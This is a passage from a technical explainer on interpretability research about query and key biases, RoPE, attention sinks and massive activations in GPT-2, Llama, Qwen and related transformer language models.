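Folding is routine in this kind of research. TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, offers it as a standard step in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module. Folding affects how to read experiments that set b_Q to zero. In a model with folded parameters, such an experiment also removes W_Q β, which stays in place in the original model.

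Yamamoto and colleagues looked at β separately in the first layer of one of their LayerNorm models. The interaction between β on the query side and the position vectors on the key side gave scores that changed steadily from one end of the row of pixels to the other. The shift in a normalisation layer can therefore by itself produce a preference for certain positions.

### Separate preferences for content and distance in Transformer-XL

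An earlier design explicitly included a vector for standing preferences. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that reads a long text in segments and reuses the vectors it computed for the previous segment. Absolute positions made this difficult, because the fifth token of one segment would have the same position vector as the fifth token of the next. The model therefore represents each key's position by its distance from the query.

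They started from a head without biases, in which each input vector is the sum of a word part and a position part. Its score also has four parts, but a different four: word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. In the last two, the query side contains only the query's own position. If only distance matters, that position should have no influence, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with learned vectors that are the same for every query. With r_(i−j) standing for the distance and W_R for the matrix that turns it into a key, the score becomes

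(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i) · (W_R r_(i−j)) + u · (W_K x_j) + v · (W_R r_(i−j))

The third part, which Dai and colleagues call a global content bias, has the same form as b_Q · (W_K x_j), with u in place of the query bias. It adds an amount to each token's score that depends on the token's content and not on the query. The fourth part, a global positional bias, favours certain distances from the query, so it does not consistently favour any particular token.

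An ordinary query bias would have to serve both purposes with one vector, since (W_Q x_i + b_Q) · (W_K x_j + W_R r_(i−j)) expands to the same formula with u and v both equal to b_Q. Transformer-XL's separate u and v let a head favour names without also making it favour particular distances. *Improve Transformer Models with Better Relative Position Embeddings* (2020) likewise describes the change as additional bias terms for queries, and notes that the language model XLNet adopted it.

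It is less clear whether u and v improve predictions. The relative position scheme that Shaw and others proposed in 2018 has neither. When Dai and colleagues used it in their model in place of their own scheme, perplexity on a collection of shuffled sentences rose from 25.2 to 25.7. But the two schemes also encode distance differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of u and v.

### Why the key bias matters under RoPE

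Kamoda and colleagues call the key bias "completely meaningless", and Cordonnier and colleagues conclude that it can always go. Both statements are correct for models such as BERT and GPT-2, which add position vectors to the input. They fail for models with RoPE, which rotate the query and the key after adding the biases. *RoPE attention is an exact forward-pass gradient step with softmax intact* (2026) writes out the score for this case. Without the division by √d, and with R_(j−i) as the rotation for the distance between the tokens, it is

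(W_Q x_i + b_Q)ᵀ R_(j−i) (W_K x_j + b_K)

Multiplying out gives four parts again, each with a rotation in the middle:

(W_Q x_i)ᵀ R_(j−i) W_K x_j
b_Qᵀ R_(j−i) W_K x_j
(W_Q x_i)ᵀ R_(j−i) b_K
b_Qᵀ R_(j−i) b_K

The last two parts were constant along a row before rotation was added. They now vary because each key is at a different distance from the query and so has a different rotation, which means the softmax no longer cancels them. The fourth part depends only on distance, so it makes a head favour some distances over others regardless of the query or key token. The third part also makes the head favour some distances, but the effect varies with the query token.

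The second part also changes, because the direction the head scores tokens against goes from W_Kᵀ b_Q to W_Kᵀ R_(j−i)ᵀ b_Q, which turns as the distance grows. The worked example shows the effect if "Mary", "ran" and "the" appear in that order, followed immediately by a zero-content query (ignoring its attention to itself), and the two coordinates form one RoPE pair.

| Rotation per token | Key bias | Weights (Mary, ran, the) |
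|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) or (3, 0) | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| 0.01 radians | (0, 0) | 0.78, 0.11, 0.11 |
| 0.01 radians | (3, 0) | 0.78, 0.11, 0.11 |
| 1 radian | (0, 0) | 0.02, 0.84, 0.14 |
| 1 radian | (3, 0) | 0.00, 0.26, 0.74 |

Slow rotation changes almost nothing, but fast rotation reverses the preference for "Mary". "Mary" is three tokens back, so its key has turned almost half a circle relative to the query, and its score falls from 2 to −1.98. The key of "ran" was at right angles to the query bias but now points mostly in the same direction, so its score is 1.82. Adding the key bias then moves most of the weight to "the", whose key was previously zero.

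A real head has many pairs that rotate at different speeds, so how the preference changes with distance depends on which pairs produce it. The slowest pair in Llama 2 turns by only about 27 degrees over a full training text. If b_Q and a token's key pointed the same way in that pair, the preference would keep at least 89 per cent of its strength (the cosine of 27 degrees) throughout the text. In the fastest pair, it would change sign within two tokens.

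Folding LayerNorm's shift β into the key bias gives an effective bias of W_K β + b_K. With RoPE, this bias no longer cancels in the softmax, so it affects attention even in models whose designers omitted b_K.

苏剑林 (2023), one of RoPE's inventors, tested in *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term* whether the biases help a model handle texts longer than those it trained on. The experiment compared two language models that were trained on 512-token texts and differed only in whether their queries and keys had biases. At that length, next-token accuracy was 52.8 per cent with biases and 52.4 per cent without. At 4,096 tokens, it was 39.6 per cent with biases and 17.9 per cent without. In the one layer that 苏剑林 plotted, for a single text, the fourth part of the score was the largest and declined with distance, which kept attention on nearby tokens. According to a note added later, the gain on long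 texts was unstable in repeated tests, so the experiment is better evidence that key biases can have an effect than that they are worth adding.

苏剑林 had expected the second part, b_Qᵀ R_(j−i) W_K x_j, to be small, assuming that keys point in all directions about equally. That may be a fair approximation for many keys, but it doesn't cover the case that matters here, where tokens of one type have keys that share a direction.

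Yamamoto and colleagues measured the effect of the key bias, b_K, in a one-layer version of their image model with RoPE. The model's heads tended to attend to the object on one particular side, whatever the two objects were. The contribution of b_K to this tendency varied clearly with the distance between the objects, but most of the tendency remained when the researchers left that contribution out of the calculation. The keys of the different objects lay mostly along a single line, so they shared a large component, which RoPE rotates just as it rotates a key bias.

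## How GPT-2 comes to attend to the first token

Ran-Milo and colleagues traced GPT-2's preference for the first token from the model's parameters to its attention weights. They studied the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters, 12 layers of 12 heads and a residual stream of 768 coordinates. They argue that the first layer turns the first position's vector into a few very large numbers. In most later heads, the key projection picks up these numbers and the query bias turns them into a high attention score.

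The first token is easy to trace. The causal mask lets it attend only to itself, so its vector depends only on the token's embedding and the position vector p_1.

### From a position vector to three large coordinates

To isolate what the first layer's MLP does with a position vector, Ran-Milo and colleagues define the effective positional encoding (EPE) of position i as

EPE_i = p_i + MLP_1(p_i)

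This is the position vector plus the MLP's output when given only the position vector. When the model runs, the MLP receives position and token together, after the layer's attention and a LayerNorm. The definition is only an approximation because an MLP is not linear, so its output for the two together is not the sum of its outputs for each.

Ran-Milo and colleagues checked the approximation by applying the MLP to token embeddings with and without p_i and taking the difference. They compared this difference with EPE_i using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The median was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first. When they included the first layer's attention and normalisation, the median at the first position fell to 0.76, which means that about 58 per cent of the squared length of the layer's position signal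 lies along EPE_1. The EPE therefore approximates the MLP alone very well, but the whole layer only roughly.

Nearly all of EPE_1 is in coordinates 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Measured in standard deviations, the squared distances from the mean must add up to 768 across the 768 coordinates, so these three account for at least 88 per cent of the total. Such extremely large values, which occur in a few coordinates of a few tokens and are nearly the same for every input, are called massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports them in many models, and in GPT-2 only at the starting token.

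Dial (2025) had already traced coordinate 447 through the same model in *the curious case of the bos token*, where it reaches about 3,000 at the first position. But Dial found that the MLP in layer 2, not layer 1, produced most of the growth. The two accounts are compatible if the first MLP creates a pattern that a later one enlarges. Ran-Milo and colleagues mention that later MLPs process the position vectors in a similar way, but they describe the effect as weaker, which is hard to reconcile with Dial's measurements. Their experiments give better evidence about where the signal starts than about where it reaches its final size.

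### From large coordinates to a high score

Before a head reads the first token's vector, LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which the few huge values largely determine. As Sun and colleagues explain, this pushes the ordinary values towards zero while the huge ones remain large. For example, a vector with 3,000 in one coordinate and 5 in each of the other 767 has a standard deviation of 108, so the large coordinate becomes about 28 and the others about −0.04.

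After this step, a head receives almost the same vector for the first token, whichever word it is. The vectors are already very similar before normalisation. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports that pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere in the text.

The query bias contributes g · x_j to a head's preference for a token with vector x_j, where g = W_Kᵀ b_Q. This contribution is large for the first token if g has large entries in the same coordinates as the token's vector, with matching signs. Ran-Milo and colleagues examined g in the 96 heads of layers 4 to 11, leaving out the other layers because sinks are weaker there. They found that the entries at the three special coordinates were systematically larger in magnitude than the rest. To check the signs, they measured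 the cosine similarity between b_Q and W_K EPE_j, the key content that the position signal produces. The similarity was strongly positive in most heads at the first position and mostly negative at later positions.

They then computed b_Q · (W_K x_j) with the model's actual vectors on 300 texts, each cut to 40 tokens: 100 film-review sentences, 100 school mathematics problems and 100 programming tasks. The values for the first position were much higher than those for all the others, and clearly separated from them.

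Dial tested the same link by changing the key and measuring the effect on attention. Using a short prompt, Dial scaled coordinate 447 of the first token up or down by a step of 0.1, just after LayerNorm. In layers 4 to 11, scaling it up increased the attention to the first token for 99.9 per cent of combinations of head and later position. Almost every query must therefore have a positive dot product with the column of W_K that multiplies this coordinate. But the query includes the bias b_Q, so the test can't distinguish the effect of the bias from that of something the tokens have in common.

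Dial observed that, in some heads, most queries had a negative dot product with the first token's complete key. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous result, because a token with a negative score can still get most of the attention if the other tokens score lower. In the head that Dial examined more closely, the score turned negative only after the key bias was included, and GPT-2's key bias has no effect on the attention weights.

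### Breaking the circuit

The measurements so far show that the parts fit together. To find out whether the sink depends on them, Ran-Milo and colleagues altered the model in nine ways and measured how much attention the first position still received. They averaged this attention over the 96 heads and over queries in the second half of each text, because early tokens have few other tokens to attend to. Evenly spread attention would give the first position a weight of about 0.034.

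| Change to the model | Mean weight on the first position | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| b_Q set to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| p_1 replaced by p_2 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| EPE directions of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Raw position directions swapped in the same way | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% |
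| All position vectors removed | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| W_K columns for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 set to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Three random W_K columns set to zero | 0.563 | 100.0% |

The first token's input combines a word embedding and a position vector. Erasing the word embedding makes almost no difference to the attention sink, which rules out the word's identity as the cause. Replacing the position vector with the second position's destroys the sink, and the first position then receives half the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly.

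The two swaps test which form of the position signal matters. In the first, Ran-Milo and colleagues measured how far the first MLP's output at position 1 extends along EPE_1, replaced that component with one of equal length along EPE_2, and made the reverse change at position 2. Attention to position 1 fell to about an even share, and they report that the sink moved to position 2. The same swap with the directions of p_1 and p_2 left the sink where it was, which counts against the idea that later heads recognise the first position by its raw vector. This second swap is a weaker control than it looks, though, because its size depends on how far the MLP's output extends along p_1. If that component is short, the swap changes very little and the sink would survive under almost any explanation. The paper does not give the lengths.

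Deleting three random columns of W_K had no effect, so the damage from deleting the special three depends on which columns they are. This test is also fairly easy to pass, because most coordinates of the first token are close to zero after LayerNorm, and the columns that multiply them contribute little to its key. A harder control would delete columns that matter about as much for other tokens.

Skipping all the MLPs and removing all the position vectors are much cruder changes, so their effects are harder to interpret. Half of the sink remains without the MLPs, which is surprising if it depends on an MLP to transform the position signal. LayerNorm may be part of the reason, because without the MLPs' contributions p_1 makes up a larger share of the first token's vector, which LayerNorm then scales up. Without position vectors, the first position still gets nearly three times an even share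 of attention, possibly because the first token is the only one that attends only to itself.

### What carries the rest of the sink

Without the query bias, the first position still gets 0.251 of the attention, about seven times an even share. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore go too far in describing each component of the circuit as necessary, though the description is close to the truth for the first position's vector.

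The loss looks smaller still when measured in scores. If every head behaved like the average and scored all the other tokens equally, the first token would need to score about 3.6 higher than the others to get a weight of 0.563, and about 2.25 higher to get 0.251. Setting b_Q to zero would then have removed a little over a third of the first token's advantage. This is only a rough guide because real heads differ, but it suggests that the query bias is one of several contributors and perhaps not the largest.

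Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that there are other contributing factors, which they leave to later work. One candidate is W_Q β, the constant from LayerNorm's shift. They used the standard published model and do not mention folding β into the bias, so this constant probably remained when they set b_Q to zero.

Content that all the tokens share can also act as a query bias. The average similarity of 0.62 that Timkey and van Schijndel found between ordinary tokens is very high for vectors with 768 coordinates. In layer 11, only three coordinates supplied 81 per cent of the similarity between random tokens. Dial found the same kind of overlap between positions and suggested that it helps to explain why the queries are so similar. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that a constant feature could take the place of b_Q in models without a query bias. GPT-2 could use both, and to test this,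 one could average W_Q x_i over many tokens, leaving out b_Q, and take the dot product with the first token's key.

The sink that survives the deletion of the three key columns may have a different explanation. If nearly all of the first token's normalised vector lies in those coordinates, deleting them leaves a key with almost no content of its own. Ignoring terms shared by the whole row, its score is then close to zero. The first token can still receive the most attention if the other tokens' scores are negative, and there are signs that they are. The query bias tends to point away from the keys that later positions' EPEs produce, and Dial found that the complete keys of later tokens mostly point away from the direction the queries favour.

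The experiment with b_Q also has its own problem, because it changes more than one term of the score. The first token's vector stays the same, since that token attends only to itself. Every other token distributes its attention differently from the first layer onwards and so copies different information. By layer 4, this has changed both the queries and the keys that compete with the first token's. The fall from 0.563 to 0.251 combines these changes with the direct loss of b_Q · (W_K x_1), and they could have made the fall larger or smaller. A cleaner test would record the queries and keys of a normal run and subtract that one term from the scores of one head at a time. It would also show whether most heads lose about half of their sink or half of the heads lose nearly all of it, which can't be determined from the average over 96 heads.

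### An earlier account from Llama 2

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) reports a similar chain of events in Llama 2, though it started from a different question. Cancedda ranked the directions of the residual stream by how strongly they affect the model's final step, which converts vectors into word predictions. The bottom 5 per cent, which Cancedda calls "dark", have very little direct effect on the predicted word.

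In the 13-billion-parameter model, removing the dark directions after the early layers made predictions much worse because it changed the first token's vector. The MLP in layer 3 adds a very long vector to the first token, almost entirely in the dark directions, and this vector remains until the last few layers remove it. To test whether the first token was responsible, Cancedda swapped dark components between different texts at the same position. This changes every token except the first, whose vector is identical in all the texts, and predictions no longer became much worse. Removing the dark directions from the first token alone made them much worse again. When Cancedda kept the dark directions and deleted a quarter of all directions after layer 12, the average prediction error rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

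Cancedda looked for other tokens that many queries attend to about equally, selecting those with a high average attention weight and a low variance across queries. About 3 per cent of token-layer pairs qualified. From about layer 13 onwards, these tokens' vectors had an unusually large dark part but pointed in a different direction from the first token's vector. Cancedda could not determine whether these tokens are additional sinks or serve another purpose.

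Cancedda describes the middle of the process, in which an early MLP puts a very large vector on the first token, and tests this description mainly through prediction error. He does not explain why so many queries give that vector a high score. Dial showed that queries in GPT-2 share a direction, but not which part of the query is responsible. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the large vector back to p_1 and identified b_Q as one source of the shared direction. Llama 2 has neither a learned position vector nor a query bias, so it must distinguish the first token, and make its queries consistently score it highly, by other means.

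## Standing preferences in models without a query bias

Many current models have no query or key biases, but their heads can still have strong standing preferences. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for Meta's Llama models that multiply the normalised residual stream by W_Q and W_K and add no constant. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B also lack these biases. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models have both, but Qwen2.5's successor, Qwen3, drops them and normalises every query and key instead.

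The presence of a query bias is a poor predictor of the size of a model's attention sink. Park and colleagues (2026) found that the first token received about twice as much attention in Llama 3.1-8B, which has no query bias, as in Qwen2.5-7B, which has one.

### The mean query

Write each query in a head as the mean query q̄ plus a deviation δ_i. Leaving aside RoPE and the division by √d, the score becomes

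s_ij = q̄ · k_j + δ_i · k_j

For any fixed key, the first part is the same for every query, and the second part averages to zero over the queries because the deviations from the mean query average to zero. The mean query therefore has the same effect as b_Q in the four-part expansion: it favours tokens whose vectors lie along W_Kᵀ q̄.

If x̄ is the average of the vectors that the head reads, then, as Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, write,

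q̄ = W_Q x̄ + b_Q

Deleting b_Q leaves W_Q x̄, which is zero only if the average input is zero or W_Q happens to cancel it.

Unlike b_Q, the mean query depends on which tokens are averaged. In the worked example with "Mary", "ran" and "the", the four complete queries were (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0). If W_Q x_i produced the same four vectors in a head without a bias, the attention weights would be the same. The mean of these vectors is (0.75, 0.75), which gives "Mary" and "ran" a score of 1.5 each and "the" a score of 0, whereas the bias alone favoured only "Mary". The preference for "ran" comes from two of the four queries and would disappear in a text without such queries.

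### Where the shared part comes from

A feature that is active on every token at about the same strength adds nearly the same vector to every query, just as a bias would. But a feature that is active on only some tokens also shifts the mean query, as in the earlier example of a head whose queries favour names only at titles. A large mean query therefore does not prove that every query has a large constant part.

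LayerNorm's learned shift is another source of standing preferences, but Llama uses RMSNorm, which has no shift. RMSNorm's learned scale γ can enlarge a component that the tokens already share in the residual stream, but it cannot create one.

Residual stream vectors tend to share a component. Godey and colleagues (2024) drew pairs of vectors at random from many trained transformers and found that they usually point in similar directions. They found the same pattern in models that read characters or bytes, and in speech models, where the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. These results count against an earlier explanation, that the similarity arises because training pushes the embeddings of rare tokens away from the rest. Godey and colleagues also cite a study of language models in which subtracting the average vector removed nearly all the similarity.

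Researchers tested how a shared component affects attention by adding one fixed vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block with BERT's initial settings. As they lengthened this vector, the attention scores moved further from zero and the softmax gave more weight to fewer tokens. The effect was small for short vectors.

They then followed one training run of MultiBERT, a retrained BERT with saved checkpoints. In each head, the mean query and the mean key drifted along nearly the same line. This would be very unlikely by chance, because two random directions in 64 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. The two means drifted in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last layers. BERT has query and key biases, so the drift could be in the biases, the average input or both.

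Godey and colleagues suggest that this drift helps heads to concentrate their attention, because it makes the products of queries and keys larger. However, part of that increase has no effect. If k̄ is the mean key, then

q̄ · k_j = q̄ · k̄ + q̄ · (k_j − k̄)

The first term is the same for every token, so in a model like BERT the softmax cancels it. Drift in the two means, however large, changes the attention weights only if the keys also come to differ from one another along the direction of the mean query.

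### Keys that point away from the mean query

Keys do differ along that direction, enough to predict which tokens a head will ignore. In *Q-Filters*, Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025) used this to save memory on long texts by discarding stored keys and values. They collected queries from each head of Llama-3.1-8B and computed their singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for the most of the vectors' squared length, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. In every head they tested, the queries' average was clearly non-zero along the first direction, u, and near zero along all the others. The mean query therefore points along u, and a key's average score is roughly a positive constant times u · k_j.

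In the vast majority of heads, most keys have a negative dot product with u, so longer keys tend to have lower scores. This explains why Devoto and others found earlier that short keys receive more attention. In most heads of Llama-3.2-1B, u · k_j tracked the average attention to a token more closely than the key's length did.

Godey and colleagues (2025) computed u once for each head from a sample of text, and got nearly the same direction from different text collections. They kept only the keys with the highest values of u · k_j. When they kept one key in 64 in Llama-3.1-8B, leaving the first two layers uncompressed, the model still found a fact planted in a long text in 91 per cent of tests. The selection never uses the current query, so its success depends entirely on preferences that hold across queries. But a planted fact stands out, and its keys may too, so the test may overstate how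 well the method works for ordinary sentences.

Park, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *KEYDIFF*, reached a similar result from the keys alone. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the keys least similar to the others received the most attention, whichever query the researchers examined. The rank correlation between a key's dissimilarity and its attention averaged 0.94 over 24 layers. Most keys lay within a small angle of the mean key, and most queries within a small angle of the mean query. The two means had a negative cosine similarity in every head. The keys furthest from the mean key were aligned with the mean query, so a token attracts attention from most queries when its key points away from the other keys and towards the queries.

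Park and colleagues also prove a link between these angles. Let a be the cosine similarity between a query and the mean key, which is negative, and let b be the similarity between the same query and a favoured key, which is positive. Their bound on the similarity between the favoured key and the mean key simplifies to

1 − (b − a)²/2

With a = −0.2 and b = 0.5, which are realistic values for Llama, the bound is about 0.76. A favoured key could therefore point mostly the same way as the mean key. In trained Llama models it usually points the opposite way, but the proof does not imply this.

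### How a Llama-type model marks the first token

The first token is the clearest example of such a key. In Llama-type models, which have no learned position vectors, the causal mask distinguishes it from other tokens. The first token attends only to itself, so each head copies its value vector undiluted. Every later token receives an average of several value vectors, which partly cancel.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, describe this with a simple model in which all value vectors have length one and the same cosine similarity c with a common direction. The expected squared length of a head's output at position i is then

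c² + (1 − c²) Σ_m a_im²

The sum of squared attention weights is one for the first token and 1/n for a token that spreads its attention evenly over n others. In Llama-3.1-8B without its start-of-text token, the output of the first attention layer had an average length of 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. Peng and colleagues also cite experiments in which a token in the middle of a text became a sink when it was stopped from attending to earlier tokens, but not when its vector was lengthened.

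Because this signal comes from the mask, it works for almost any token. Sun and colleagues (2026) placed every token in the vocabulary at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent developed massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. The start-of-text token helps only in the lowest layers. When Peng and colleagues removed it from Llama-3.1-8B, the share of heads with a sink fell in the first two layers but stayed at 95 per cent from the third layer onwards.

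In Mistral-7B, by contrast, massive activations appear on the first full stop rather than the first token when the start token is absent, as *House of Cards* reports. When the text begins with the start token, they appear on that token instead of the full stop. Peng and colleagues found that removing the start token reduced the share of Mistral's heads with a first-token sink from 87 to 2 per cent. They attribute this to training with a sliding window, in which later tokens cannot see the start of the text, so the model learns to recognise the start token's embedding rather than the first position. This is plausible, but Mistral and Llama differ in other ways too.

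Full stops and line breaks can become sinks by behaving like the first token. According to Sun and colleagues (2026), the embeddings of these tokens nearly align with the learned scale of RMSNorm, which makes their normalised vectors unusually long. In early layers the tokens therefore attend mostly to themselves, so their attention output is almost as free of other tokens' information as the first token's.

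### Where the massive activations begin

An early MLP then gives the marked token its massive activations. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that these activations appear abruptly in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B and layer 4 of Llama-2-13B. The Llama-2-13B result agrees with Cancedda's account of that model if Cancedda's layer 3 is numbered from zero. In Llama-2-7B the massive activations are in coordinates 1415 and 2533. Late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

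More recent papers try to explain how one MLP can do this. A Llama-type MLP computes

W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that for the affected tokens in Llama-2-7B, SiLU has little effect. The MLP then multiplies two linear functions of the same input, and its output in each affected coordinate is close to

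λ (s · x)²

Here s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number that differs between coordinates. Because the alignment with s is squared, a token twice as well aligned gets an output four times as large, which separates a few tokens sharply from the rest. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so their massive activations appear together and in fixed proportions.

Other papers place the cause elsewhere in the same layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. When that coordinate passes a certain level, the output develops massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a study of Qwen3-4B that the MLP is the main cause and that RMSNorm controls the size of the activations. In layer 7, the RMSNorm before the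 MLP has large scale values in just those coordinates where the first token is strong, and the MLP then amplifies the result.

These accounts mostly fit together. Peng and colleagues describe how attention marks the token, and the others describe how the MLP amplifies the mark. Sun and colleagues (2026) absorb the scale of RMSNorm into the MLP's weights, so their direction s already includes the effect that Shi and colleagues describe. Mao and colleagues make the most specific claim, which would follow if s lay almost entirely along one coordinate. Anyone with a model's weights could check this directly.

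This kind of MLP is not essential, however. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens. In the standard version, the largest activation was 3,818, and 46 per cent of heads had a sink. When they replaced every MLP with more attention layers, the largest activation was only 637, but 74 per cent of heads had a sink. Without MLPs, the large values built up gradually over several layers.

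### How RMSNorm makes the vector constant

Massive activations vary a little from text to text, but RMSNorm removes most of the variation. It also shrinks the ordinary values almost to zero, as LayerNorm does in GPT-2. In Llama-2-7B, the two large coordinates average about 2,557 and −1,507 (Sun et al., 2024), and RMSNorm reduces them to about 55 and −33.

The normalised vector stays the same as long as the two large values keep the same ratio. If both rise by 5 per cent, for example, the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by also rises by 5 per cent. The two values vary nearly in proportion across texts: their standard deviations are 141 and 83, each 5.5 per cent of that value's average.

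The first token's key is then almost entirely a fixed combination of two columns of W_K, whichever word comes first. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the keys of such tokens usually vary in only one or two dimensions, although keys in these models have 128. The dot product of this fixed key with the mean query is a fixed number for each head, as is the contribution of a query bias to a fixed key's score.

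Interventions support this account. When Sun and colleagues (2024) set the massive activations of Llama-2-13B to zero in the layer where they first appear, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting these activations to their average over many texts left perplexity at 4.88, and setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the sink token's whole vector with a stored average, and this also preserved performance. In Llama-2-7B, the variance of the normalised vector's coordinates across texts was about 0.0001 for the sink token and about 1 for ordinary tokens.

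Massive activations are only one way to produce a constant vector. Sun and colleagues (2026) changed the normalisation in their 7-billion-parameter model and trained it again:

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each block (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| RMSNorm before and after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| As above, but with only queries and keys normalised on input | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
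| A bounded function of each coordinate in place of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The sinks persisted in every version. The last version had the most, even though it treats each coordinate separately and so cannot use one huge value to suppress the others. Its heads still attended to the first token, so the model must have marked that token in some other way.

The size of the massive activations also matters little once they dominate the vector. Without weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, the largest activation rose above 12,000, but the share of heads with a sink fell to 34 per cent. The length of the keys had a much clearer effect. When each key had 8 numbers, 4 per cent of heads had a sink, compared with 46 per cent when each key had 128. Sun and colleagues suggest that longer keys leave more room to separate the first token's key from the others.

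### From the constant vector to a high score

Chen and colleagues measured this separation. The sink token's normalised vector is almost at right angles to those of ordinary tokens before the key projection, but afterwards the cosine similarity between the sink key and an ordinary key is about −0.55. Ordinary queries have a similarity of about +0.50 with the sink key and about −0.20 with ordinary keys. Their similarity with the sink key varies little through the middle layers.

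This matches the scores Sun and colleagues (2024) saw in Llama-2-7B. Most scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while those for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive.

The figure of +0.50 also means that ordinary queries share a component, although Llama has no query bias to provide it. The massive activations cannot be the source, because only a few tokens have them. But Sun and colleagues (2024) found 10 other coordinates in Llama-2-7B, and 25 in Llama-2-13B, that are large for many different tokens. Those with the same sign on most tokens would contribute to the mean query.

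The sink could be a second source. When most tokens attend strongly to it, they copy nearly the same vector from it, as Sun and colleagues (2024) observed. That vector enters the residual stream of every later token, so a sink in one layer could help supply the constant part of the queries in the next. Removing these components one at a time from the input to W_Q, while leaving the keys unchanged, would show how much each contributes.

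### Why the preference survives rotation

As with a query bias under RoPE, only the slowly rotating coordinate pairs can carry a preference that holds at every distance. Chen and colleagues found the sink's advantage in these pairs. Two coordinates supplied about 75 per cent of the positive part of the sink's score, and in about 80 per cent of cases they formed a single RoPE pair. They typically came from around pair 55 of 64 (higher-numbered pairs rotate more slowly).

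With Llama 2's settings, rotation turns pair 55 by about 86 degrees over a full text. If the query and the sink key pointed the same way at distance zero, only 7 per cent of the preference would remain at the far end. But if the query's constant part starts 43 degrees to one side, the two line up halfway through the text, and at least 73 per cent of the maximum remains throughout. At least one of the two vectors must use both coordinates of the pair to create this offset, which may be one reason why the coordinates come in pairs. Chen and colleagues give the related reason that a query using only one coordinate would lose its match with the key as rotation moved the key's component into the other coordinate.

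They interpret the use of slow pairs as evidence that the model actively protects the sink from rotation. A simpler explanation is that training can strengthen a preference for a distant token only in coordinates where that preference is consistent, and it is not consistent in the fast pairs.

### Does the length or the direction of a key matter?

The score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine similarity between the two vectors, so a sink's high score could come from a long key or from one that is well aligned with the query. *SinkRouter* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that the start token's keys are shorter than other keys in models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the high score comes from alignment. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) found the same in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model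 that processes video, sound and text. Setting only the largest coordinate of each sink key to zero removed most of the sink and reduced accuracy on one set of questions about videos from 65.8 to 61.3 per cent.

Both this finding and the finding that key length predicts attention are correct, because the effect of length depends on the key's direction. Greater length raises a key's score if the key points towards the query and lowers it if the key points away. Ordinary keys in Llama mostly point away from the queries, so greater length usually lowers their scores.

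Suppose, for illustration, that a query has length 15, the sink key has length 5, and 1,000 ordinary keys each have length 15. With d = 128 and the cosine similarities that Chen and colleagues measured, the sink scores 3.3 and the others −4.0, so the sink gets about 60 per cent of the attention. If the ordinary keys also had length 5, they would score −1.3, and the sink's share would fall to 9 per cent. Direction determines which token becomes the sink, but much of the sink's advantage comes from the length of the other keys.

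The direction of the keys can also be enough to create a standing preference. Qwen3 normalises its keys, which makes their lengths roughly equal, but Qwen3-4B still has a large first-token sink.

### Differences between architectures

The opposition between the sink key and the other keys is not universal. For eleven models, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the first token's key and the mean of all the other keys:

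| Model | Similarity of the first key to the mean of the others | Mean weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | −0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | −0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma2-2B | −0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma2-9B | −0.42 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.14 | 0.03 |
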